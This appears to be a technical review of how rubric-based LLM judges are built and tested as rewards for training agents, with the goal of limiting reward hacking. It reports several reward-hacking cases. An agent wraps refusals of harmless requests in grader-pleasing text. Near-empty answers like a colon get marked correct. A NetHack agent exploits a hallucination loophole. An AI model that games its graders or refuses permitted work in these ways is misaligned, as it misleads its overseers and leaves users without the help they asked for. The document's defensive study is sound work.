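
The "rubric-free" judges, also language models, had their own written instructions. Their prompt lists the five specific qualities in the table and includes an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. So the experiment compares one set of criteria with another that covers what the rubrics left out. Factual correctness is scored by the number of false claims, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. A user who wants thorough answers might not mind losing some conciseness, but few users would accept more false medical claims, however long the answer.

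The decline was smaller when the researchers tested the same agent on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight is on things to avoid. The overall rating fell by 0.24. Excluding ties, most of the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained agent on 57% of questions, compared with 82% in the original test. Better-balanced rubrics can't explain the smaller decline, because the agent had trained on the original rubrics in both cases.

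A developer can sort their criteria in the same way and add up the weights in each group. If nearly all the weight is on things to include, it makes sense to add criteria against false, irrelevant and repetitive content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step, but their results don't show how well it works.

### Users' criteria change as they read answers

Asking the user more questions at the start will fill some of these gaps, but users often don't know exactly what they want until they have seen some answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine people who build products with language models up to 40 minutes to set up automatic checks on GPT-3.5's output for a simple task. The model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. The participants used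 a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria, asks the user to grade sample outputs as good or bad, and keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

Grading the outputs led participants to change their criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether the output could list "Nike" when the tweet contained "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

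Participants also used the same words to mean different things. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but one participant wanted Nike left out while another wanted it listed without the "#". EvalGen gave both a check that looked for the "#" character, which matched only what the second participant wanted.

It is therefore better for users to grade some real outputs before anyone finalizes the criteria. The two participants who did this found it very useful, and one discovered rules that the task prompt didn't mention. A participant who had started with the criteria thought everyone should have to look at 20 or more outputs first. Users should also give reasons for their grades and be able to change the grades later. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, and a rubric based on such grades would be stricter than the user.

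Some changes to the criteria don't bring them closer to what the user wants. The participants who changed "all" to "most" may have realised that a few stray items did no harm, or they may have settled for what GPT-3.5 could manage. If they settled, the looser criterion would be a poor reward, because a trained agent might be able to meet the original one. To find out, a developer could ask the user whether "most" would still be acceptable if the model were much better.

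Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, since they depend partly on which outputs people see. Their study was small and short, and it didn't involve training an agent. But training changes an agent's outputs, so users may have to look at new samples and revise their criteria. This is one reason some developers update rubrics during training.

### Writing bad answers on purpose

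Users can only react to the outputs they see, and an untrained agent may not yet produce outputs that exploit the criteria. Someone therefore has to test the criteria by deliberately trying to write an answer that meets all of them but that the user would reject. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France only checks that the answer names Paris, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

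Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this test and use the results to repair the rubric:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that is meant to pass every criterion while failing the task, and it describes the defect.
2. The judge scores the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. Another model, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and seriously harms the answer.
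4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect, using a record of earlier attacks so that it doesn't undo previous repairs.
5. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds in a row without a change.

Yang and colleagues measured the rubrics' quality by how often the better of two answers got the higher score. The average over nine test sets rose from 70.1% with the initial rubrics to 77.1% with the repaired ones. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

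The attacker had to write out a complete bad answer. When it only described possible defects, accuracy reached only 71.7%, and the repaired rubrics were worse than the originals on two of the nine test sets. Yang and colleagues think that repairs for imaginary defects can penalise good answers. A developer who asks a language model to criticise a rubric, without asking for an answer that exploits it, may have the same problem.

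The repaired rubrics also worked better in training. Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train three small Qwen agents on 2,000 real user requests, and compared their method with four other ways of generating rubrics. Their method came first on 13 of 15 measures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, the smallest agent won 15.6% of comparisons before training, 18.2% after training with the initial rubrics, and 24.3% after training with the repaired ones. Many of the other gains were much smaller.

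These results don't measure reward hacking directly. GPT-4.1 graded all the trained agents, and the judge during training was the closely related GPT-4.1-mini, so the two may miss the same faults. A single language model also served as the attacker, the repair model and the model that confirms defects. If that model can't identify a medical claim as false, the whole cycle will probably miss it. An expert who reads a sample of the repaired rubrics could catch some of these errors.

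### Requests that nobody can honestly fulfil

Rubrics need special attention when the only honest answer to a request is that the agent can't do it, because they can easily reward the agent for pretending it can.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about ivermectin and COVID-19. The agent receives research excerpts that report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on hospital patients. It must give a single exact percentage, with no hedging, for the chance that the drug prevents these outcomes, but the excerpts don't support any such number.

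A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric for a question about a drug's effect. Out of 100 points, the rubric gave 15 for stating a single percentage, 15 for not hedging, and 20 for stating 0.0% in particular, because there had been no trials. But a lack of trials doesn't mean that the drug has no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest explanation that the evidence gives no figure scored 36.

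The benchmark contains 169 impossible requests of six kinds, such as questions with a false premise or sources that contradict each other. Each comes with a certificate, which is a written statement of what an honest answer may and may not claim. The test has four stages:

1. A model writes a rubric from the request and the evidence, with no hint that the request is impossible.
2. An attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as high as it can.
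3. A judge scores this answer and an honest one prepared in advance.
4. A checking model decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

The rubric fails if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 requests, depending on the model. On 45 hard requests, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, even the best model's rubrics failed on 36%. Rubrics based directly on the certificates never failed on these 45, which suggests that good rubrics are possible, although the checking model relied on the same certificates.

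Detailed criteria didn't necessarily help. A generic rubric for a decisive, well-cited answer failed on 64% of the hard requests, and seven of the eleven models failed more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as "state the threshold" shows the attacker exactly which unsupported claim to make.

A warning in the prompt helps only partly. When Qin and colleagues told three models to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, failures fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%. Only the last drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and even that result is borderline.

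The percentages depend heavily on the checking model. On the same 45 rubrics and answers, the failure rate was 33% with one checking model, 67% with another and 76% with a third. A different checking model might also change the ranking of the models that write rubrics.

The attacker is also a harsher test than ordinary use, because it reads the rubric and is told to exploit it. In a small test without an attacker, a model that hadn't seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard requests. For 13 requests, at least one of the five answers was honest, and an honest answer scored highest under the generated rubric every time. For the other five requests, none of the answers was honest. Training falls between these two tests, because the agent doesn't normally see the rubric but tries far more than five answers.

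A developer can use this method by adding a few impossible requests and similar answerable ones to the test set. With only impossible requests, a rubric that rewards every refusal would look perfect. Qin and colleagues included 48 answerable requests as controls, and rubrics from three Claude models always ranked the correct answer above both a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer. But the generic rubric also passed in a separate trial on these controls, so this check rules out only very bad rubrics.

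The developer should also test the exact rubric that will be used in training, because a good result for one draft is weak evidence about the next draft from the same model. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard requests, 27 of the requests got some rubrics that failed and some that didn't.

### A loophole that only a skilled agent could reach

Attacker models and human testers may miss loopholes that an agent finds once it becomes more capable. An early example comes from NetHack, a video game about exploring a dungeon. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 read pairs of game messages, such as "The door opens.", and choose the better one in *Motif*. They trained a small network to predict these choices and used the network's output as a reward.

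The wording of Llama 2's prompt could have unwanted effects. When the researchers told the model to prefer agents that engage in combat, the resulting reward encouraged attacks on the player's pet, which had ranked among the worst actions under the original prompt. A user who asks for more fighting probably doesn't want the agent to attack the pet, but wouldn't think to say so.

In the hardest task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The researchers combined the reward based on Llama 2 with a reward from the game for reaching the Oracle. The agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts, on a task where nobody had made real progress without human demonstrations. But it almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make other monsters look like random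 characters. The agent then avoided fighting these monsters until one looked like the Oracle, which the game counted as success.

The game's coded check was the faulty criterion here, not Llama 2's preferences. Agents trained only on the game's reward never found the trick, which requires surviving for thousands of turns. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the reward from Llama 2 gave the agent the skills to exploit the check. A developer who combines a rubric with coded checks could face the same risk, because a check that has always worked with a weak agent may fail with a better one.

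When the researchers reworded Llama 2's prompt but kept nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. This good result didn't show that the criterion was sound, because the loophole was still there. In a separate experiment, the researchers closed the loophole by counting success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. The agent could still complete the task, but less often.

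## Choosing and building the judge

Even when the criteria are sound, the judge must apply them correctly, including to outputs that training has shaped to score well. A developer can choose a stronger model, let it reason before scoring, give it a reference answer, have it solve the task itself, or combine several judges. Most of these options improve a judge's results on ordinary tests, but some help much less once an agent trains against the judge.

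### A stronger model

Before any training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of their panel. The judges graded the untrained agent's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. In the table, "wrongly credited" is the share of all criteria that the judge credited but the panel rejected.

| Judge | Medical: agreement | Medical: wrongly credited | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly credited |
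|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

A model's size is a poor guide to how well it judges. GPT-OSS-20B did almost as well as a model six times larger, while the somewhat larger Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited about a third of all criteria.

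The difference between judges grew in training. GPT-4o-mini gave two to four times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B on the untrained agent's answers, and about seven times as many during training. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the training count includes only new credits that all three panel members rejected, but the change is large. Training with the stronger judge also did less damage to answer quality. When the panel rated science answers without the rubric, the agent trained on GPT-4o-mini had lost 1.65 points on a 7-point scale, and the one trained on GPT-OSS-120B had lost 0.31.

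A test against human experts would have given little warning of this. Medical and science experts graded about 3,200 criteria in each subject, and Mahmoud and colleagues scored the judges against those grades using macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B, which was level with the members of the panel. However, the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models against different rubrics, so the test did not closely reproduce the conditions of training.

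The two judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used in training made the same kinds of mistake. Across four training runs there were 53,447 wrong credits, and a language model described and sorted them:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. An answer might get credit for "says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggests an alternative" without suggesting one.
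- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported.
- In 29%, the answer covered the right topic, or a related idea, but didn't make the claim that the criterion required.

These shares hardly varied across judges or subjects, or during training. A stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them. The judges' prompt already included an instruction to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so a firmer instruction may not help much. Splitting each compound criterion into single claims looks more promising, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it.

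### The judge's skill or its lead over the agent

A developer also needs to know whether a judge that is good enough for today's agent will be good enough for the next one. The same judge will probably be good enough if hacking depends only on the judge's skill. But if hacking depends on how much more skilled the judge is than the agent, the developer has to find a better judge each time the agent improves.

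*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) takes the second view, describing hacking as a problem that worsens when the judge is weaker than the agent. It also finds that agents hack a weakened judge faster. But weakening a judge lowers both its skill and its lead over the agent, so this result fits both views.

Wang (2026) tried to separate the two in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using GRPO to train two Qwen agents, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, saw no reference answers, and gave a verdict without reasoning first. Wang tested 12 judge–agent pairs, most of them in several runs.

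Wang measured a judge's skill by its discrimination, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The lead over the agent, or gap, compares this with the agent's accuracy:

gap = logit(judge's discrimination) − logit(agent's accuracy), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

To measure the depth of hacking, Wang set each pair's pass mark at the score that 80% of the agent's right answers reached before training. The depth is the later rise in the false-positive rate at that mark, divided by the largest rise possible. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first accepted 16% of the smaller agent's wrong answers and later accepted 47%. It rose 31 points out of a possible 84, which gives a depth of about 0.37.

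Before most of the runs, Wang picked out two comparisons in which the pair with the larger gap had the less skilled judge:

| Comparison | Agent | Judge | Gap | Judge's discrimination | Steps until depth reached 0.5 | Depth in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
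| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

Both times, the agent hacked the judge sooner and more deeply in the pair with the larger gap, the opposite of what the gap view predicts. Across all 12 pairs, the depth of hacking had a rank correlation of −0.69 with discrimination (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (95% interval −0.80 to 0.34).

That still doesn't settle which view is right. With only two agents, the agent's accuracy takes only two values in the formula. Among pairs with the same agent, the gap and the discrimination therefore rank the judges identically. Only comparisons between pairs with different agents can separate the views, and 12 pairs provide too few of these. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The pairs also share judges and agents, so the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest.

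The experiment also barely tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the agent. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it was just slightly weaker, solving 58.5% of test problems to the agent's 61%. Wang found no sign that this gap had an effect, but the comparison judge had already reached a depth of 0.97, which left almost no room for a worse result.

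Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run, which used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter agent, with agents of 14 and 32 billion parameters. On the gap view, the larger agents should hack more. But in all three runs, the share of new credits that the panel rejected started at about the same level and rose by about as much. Together with Wang's comparisons, this suggests that the judge's own skill is the main factor, at least while the agent isn't far ahead of the judge. That conclusion isn't reliable for an agent that can do things the judge can't follow.

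Across the range of judges in Wang's 12 pairs, a more skilled judge mostly prevented damage and did not guarantee a better agent. No pair raised the agent's accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points. Rewards from the answer key raised the larger agent's accuracy by 5.4 points but had no detectable effect on the smaller one. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy stayed flat. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller agent's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

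On both views, a developer's first step is to use the most skilled judge available. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger judges kept producing better agents even when the judge was already bigger than the agent. But size is a reliable guide only within a family of models. Wang's three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo).

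### Reasoning before scoring

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which usually makes a judge more accurate on a test. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it also makes the judge's verdicts a better reward for training.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the true reward and had it score about 164,000 responses to ordinary user requests from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores. Some judges learned to give the score directly, while others learned to reason before scoring, first by copying GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three agents on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the agents' responses to 1,000 new requests.

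In the table, agreement is a chance-corrected measure in which 100 would mean identical scores.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's view of the trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, copied reasoning of medium length | 86.0 | Some improvement |
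| 4B, copied long reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, copied long reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |

Test agreement barely predicted the outcome. Three judges scored within a tenth of a point of each other but led to three different results. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

The high scores in the last two rows were misleading. GPT-OSS-120B's scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly, so Liu and colleagues read about 100 of the outputs. In all of them, the Llama agent trained on the 4B judge had refused a harmless request and surrounded the refusal with text that made it look correct to a grader. They had already written rules against manipulation into the judge's prompt, and adding rules aimed at this behaviour didn't stop GPT-OSS-120B from giving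 it high scores.

The outputs also scored well with a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama agent, which has only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A user choosing a writing assistant by this score would pick the Llama agent over Gemini 2.5, even though the Llama agent refuses to write. The two Qwen agents didn't score as high, so the result may depend on the starting model.

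Copying GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning probably made the small judges more like it, including in its weaknesses. An agent that learned to fool a small judge could then fool GPT-OSS-120B too. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that judges that learned to reason without copying were no better than judges that didn't reason. If the explanation is right, reasoning brought the reward closer to GPT-OSS-120B's judgments but not to the user's objective.

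Other experiments don't find even that advantage. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that reasoned beat judges that didn't on a fixed test, but the order usually reversed when agents trained on their scores. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of judges that check mathematics answers, found that judges that output a score directly were much harder to hack than judges that write text first, and recommends using them. These studies differ in tasks, models and measures of the truth, so they don't show that reasoning is harmful, but they do give grounds not to trust a judge just because it reasons.

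Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the judge as to train the agent. Judging outputs in pairs took about six times as long and led to the same kind of misleading output.

### A reference answer

A judge can be fooled even when it is given the right answer and only has to compare two texts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed with such a judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The agent's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and consisted of stock openings with no solution after them, but the judge kept marking them correct.

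Zhao and colleagues then tested many judges on ten near-empty responses, such as a blank space, a colon or the word "Solution". Each judge was also given the question and the reference answer. The table shows each judge's average acceptance rate over five sets of questions, its highest rate for any one response on any one set, and its agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

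| Judge | Agreement with people | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge with near-empty examples | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

None of this was visible in the agreement figures, because ordinary responses are rarely empty. Bigger models were not safer either. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced agreement with resistance to empty responses, and acceptance of such responses rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

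The last two rows show the effect of retraining. Another team had already trained Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 judged responses. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 new solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. None of the ten test responses was among them. Adding the fragments to the training data reduced the highest acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9% and left agreement with people almost unchanged. Most of the improvement over the original model, though, came from training on the 160,000 judged responses.

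This fix for a known weakness takes little effort. However, the test used a fixed list of near-empty responses, and the added examples don't train the judge on full-length solutions that contain a mistake. An agent that can no longer earn a reward by answering with only a colon may still learn to earn one with such a solution.

Reasoning wasn't a dependable defence here either. When Qwen2.5-72B reasoned first and took a majority vote over five attempts, its average acceptance fell from 51% to 5% on one set of general questions but rose from 88% to 96% on school mathematics. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut the 88% to zero, but on one set of general reasoning questions acceptance only fell from 62% to 50%. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out only for mathematics, since a judge often needs it to assess a more general answer.

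A reference answer is still worth having. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct verdict on 95% of 168 answers that it compared with a reference. A strong judge mattered most where the answers were hard to check. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that a coded rule, where one can do the comparison, is harder to hack than a model. But rules reject more right answers as the agent gets stronger, so the paper recommends using a rule alone only where it rarely accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, and combining a rule with a model elsewhere.

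### Several judges

Adding judges from different companies and rewarding only the answers they all accept may not make up for one judge's blind spots. Zhou used a panel of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, none of which saw a reference answer. After the agent had trained on the panel's verdicts, the panel accepted 55% of the agent's wrong answers in one full test, and 65% on average over three runs. The Llama model, the strictest of the three, accepted 57% on its own in the full test.

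Zhou then used the panel as the reward. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. A larger Qwen judge not used in training accepted 56% of wrong answers at first and 85% afterward.

Zhou's explanation is that judges without a reference answer all respond to the same thing, namely how plausible an answer looks. Call this plausibility *s*, and let *q*₁(*s*), *q*₂(*s*) and *q*₃(*s*) be the probabilities that each judge accepts a wrong answer with that plausibility. The argument assumes that each probability rises, or at least never falls, as *s* increases. It also assumes that the judges' remaining errors are independent once *s* is fixed. It then follows that:

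**average of *q*₁(*s*) × *q*₂(*s*) × *q*₃(*s*) ≥ (average of *q*₁) × (average of *q*₂) × (average of *q*₃)**

The left side is the panel's false-positive rate, and the right side is what that rate would be if the judges erred independently. Suppose half of an agent's wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. Three independent judges would all accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time (0.5³), but this panel does so 36.5% of the time because its judges tend to wrongly accept the same answers. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel's false-positive rate rises to 73% (0.9³). With a majority vote, it would be 97%. Zhou proves that no rule for combining the verdicts can prevent this rise, provided that an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

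Zhou's measurements can be used to test the argument. Before training, the three judges accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 24%, but it accepted 44%, which is strong evidence of shared mistakes. After training, the panel accepted 55%, compared with the 47% expected from independent errors. By then, most of the panel's failure came from the high rates of its individual members, two of which accepted more than 90% of wrong answers. The Llama and Gemma rates had both risen, although neither model had supplied any reward. This rise is better evidence of a common signal than the remaining correlation is.

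The assumption that all judges respond to the same signal is only partly true. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges and showed them to a Llama model. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama model, while those that had fooled the stronger Qwen judges partly fooled it. Some mistakes are therefore specific to one judge, and a panel can catch them. On programming problems, before any training, three of Zhou's judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, while the strictest of the three accepted 26% on its own. The other assumption, that the judges' remaining errors are independent, favours the panel. If the judges have further mistakes in common, the panel does even worse.

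Requiring unanimity also means rejecting more right answers. Zhou's figures imply that the panel accepted only about 75% of right answers before training, compared with 96% for the Qwen judge alone, and about 64% after it. A developer would pay for three judges and still withhold the reward from a quarter or more of the good outputs. A panel is more useful if one member checks something that doesn't depend on how an answer looks, because the argument no longer applies to that member.

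### Making the judge answer first

A judge can make such a check by working out its own answer, but telling it to do so isn't enough. Zhou's ordinary prompt already asked the judge to solve the problem independently. A firmer version told it to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, yet the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained agent's wrong answers.

Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the agent's, and counted an acceptance only if the two matched. The judge was the same Qwen model and could still see the agent's answer while it worked, but its false-positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. A Llama judge improved almost as much and accepted 3.5% of wrong answers. The Qwen judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones when Zhou hid the agent's answer from it.

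The reason is easy to derive. Suppose the agent's answer is wrong, and the judge reaches its own answer without being influenced by it. The judge accepts only if the two answers match. Since the agent's answer is wrong, a match means that the judge's answer is wrong too. The judge therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong:

**false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's solving accuracy**

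The accuracy here is the judge's accuracy on the problems the agent got wrong, which are likely to be harder. Zhou's judge solved 93% of problems, so the limit was 0.07. The actual rate was lower because the judge accepted a wrong answer only when it made the same mistake as the agent, and a sum has many possible wrong answers.

The bound can also be used to test whether the judge's solution is independent of the agent's answer. Under the firmer prompt, the rate of 0.719 is ten times the bound, so the agent's answer must have influenced the judge's supposed solution. A developer with an answer key for some tasks can make the same comparison for any judge that is supposed to solve problems before scoring them.

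The method also worked in training. Zhou hid the agent's answer from the judge and checked about 380 wrong answers across three runs, and none of them received the reward. Zhou also tried the method with the Gemma agent that had hacked an ordinary judge in three of five runs, and the judge that answered first accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers in all three of its runs. Some of that improvement may come from a higher token limit, since the judge that answered first could write 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256. Accuracy stayed roughly flat in both experiments, so the more accurate reward kept the agents from getting worse but didn't teach them much in such short runs.

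The protection disappears if the judge can't solve the task. Zhou tested this using best-of-16 selection on programming problems, measuring the gap between how often the judge accepted the programs it selected and how often those programs passed hidden tests. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, it grew from 59 to 64 points because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

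A judge like this also rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong. On problems beyond the judge's ability, the agent gets no reward for a right answer and may get one for repeating the judge's mistake. The method therefore suits an agent learning to do what the judge can already do, such as a small model that has to be cheap to run, but it is a poor fit for training an agent to surpass its judge. The agent is probably most likely to repeat the judge's mistakes when both are copies of one model, although Zhou's results were good even then, with an agent that couldn't reason and a judge that could.

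The answers must also be able to match, as correct solutions to an arithmetic problem do when they end in the same number. Two good replies to the reader with high blood pressure may share hardly a sentence. For such cases, Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or a set of runnable tests, but leaves this for future work. A developer might get part of the benefit by asking the judge a few factual questions before it reads the reply, such as whether taking ibuprofen with food stops it from raising blood pressure. The judge would still have to read the reply to decide whether it is clear and short enough.

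## Testing the judge before training

A developer who has chosen the criteria, the judge and its prompt can test them together before training the agent. The test that takes the least work is comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a few hundred outputs. Other tests take more work but resemble training more closely. They include altering outputs to see whether the score changes, selecting the output the judge scores highest from many, and counting how often the agent already produces outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly.

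### Agreement with human labels

People label a sample of the agent's outputs as good or bad, and the developer checks how often the judge's verdicts match the labels. A useless judge can still score fairly well on this measure. In Zhou's programming test, about 70% of the programs were wrong. A Llama judge with strict instructions rejected nearly all of the wrong programs, but also 90% of the right ones. Its verdicts were still correct on about 73% of programs, not far below the roughly 80% for a much better Qwen judge.

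Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, was 0.10 for the Llama judge and 0.69 for the Qwen judge. With gentler instructions, the Llama judge accepted 97% of the right programs and 92% of the wrong ones, for a J of 0.05. The new wording changed how many programs it accepted but made it no better at telling right programs from wrong ones.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J, the share of bad outputs caught minus the share of good outputs wrongly flagged, because it doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad outputs in the test. In one example, 83 of 1,000 outputs break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 acceptable outputs, while Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B is right more often (90% against 85%), but Judge A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). If outputs were rewarded for following the rule,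 Judge A would reward 24% of the violations and Judge B 43%. The paper is about comparing finished models, but its argument matters even more for a reward, because training changes the mix.

J is also the difference that keeps training pointed in the right direction when a judge's errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out its effect on GRPO. Let *p* be the share of bad outputs, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and η the learning rate. Then:

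**rate of change of *p* = −η × (J/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²**

If J is below zero, bad outputs come to dominate. In an experiment that trained a Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial noise, the outcome flipped at J = 0, as predicted. The formula doesn't cover errors that the agent can learn to cause.

J also gives both kinds of error equal weight. A judge that accepts 60% of good outputs and no bad ones has the same J as one that accepts every good output and 40% of bad ones. Only the second judge would reward the agent for bad outputs, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) ties false positives more directly to reward hacking than false negatives. A developer should therefore look at the two rates separately and use many bad outputs to measure the false-positive rate, because a judge that accepts none of 300 bad outputs may still accept 1% of them in general.

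### How much the labels can support

On many tasks people disagree about which outputs are good, which limits how well any judge can agree with them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. A developer who quoted only the first figure would greatly overstate how well the judge agrees with experts.

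A fairer test compares the judge's agreement with people to those people's agreement with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It reports the judge's kappa, with a confidence interval, alongside the kappas for all ten pairs of five experts. Collot and colleagues object that kappa depends on the mix of outputs and measures consistency, not accuracy. The judge's two error rates are more useful when the truth is known. Otherwise, kappa is reasonable as long as the judge and the people label the same outputs.

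Developers often adjust a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the labels, which makes that agreement a poor guide to its accuracy on new cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 code directories, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them, but with the same prompt it matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the original 15, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

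Tuning may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored only 15 directories, and a language model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so the judge may have agreed less with that model than with the engineers. Fifteen cases are also so few that, even without tuning, 12 matches would be consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

Over four rounds of changes to the rubric, agreement on the full set fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. The only real gain, to 51.9%, came from making the judge write its reasons before its score.

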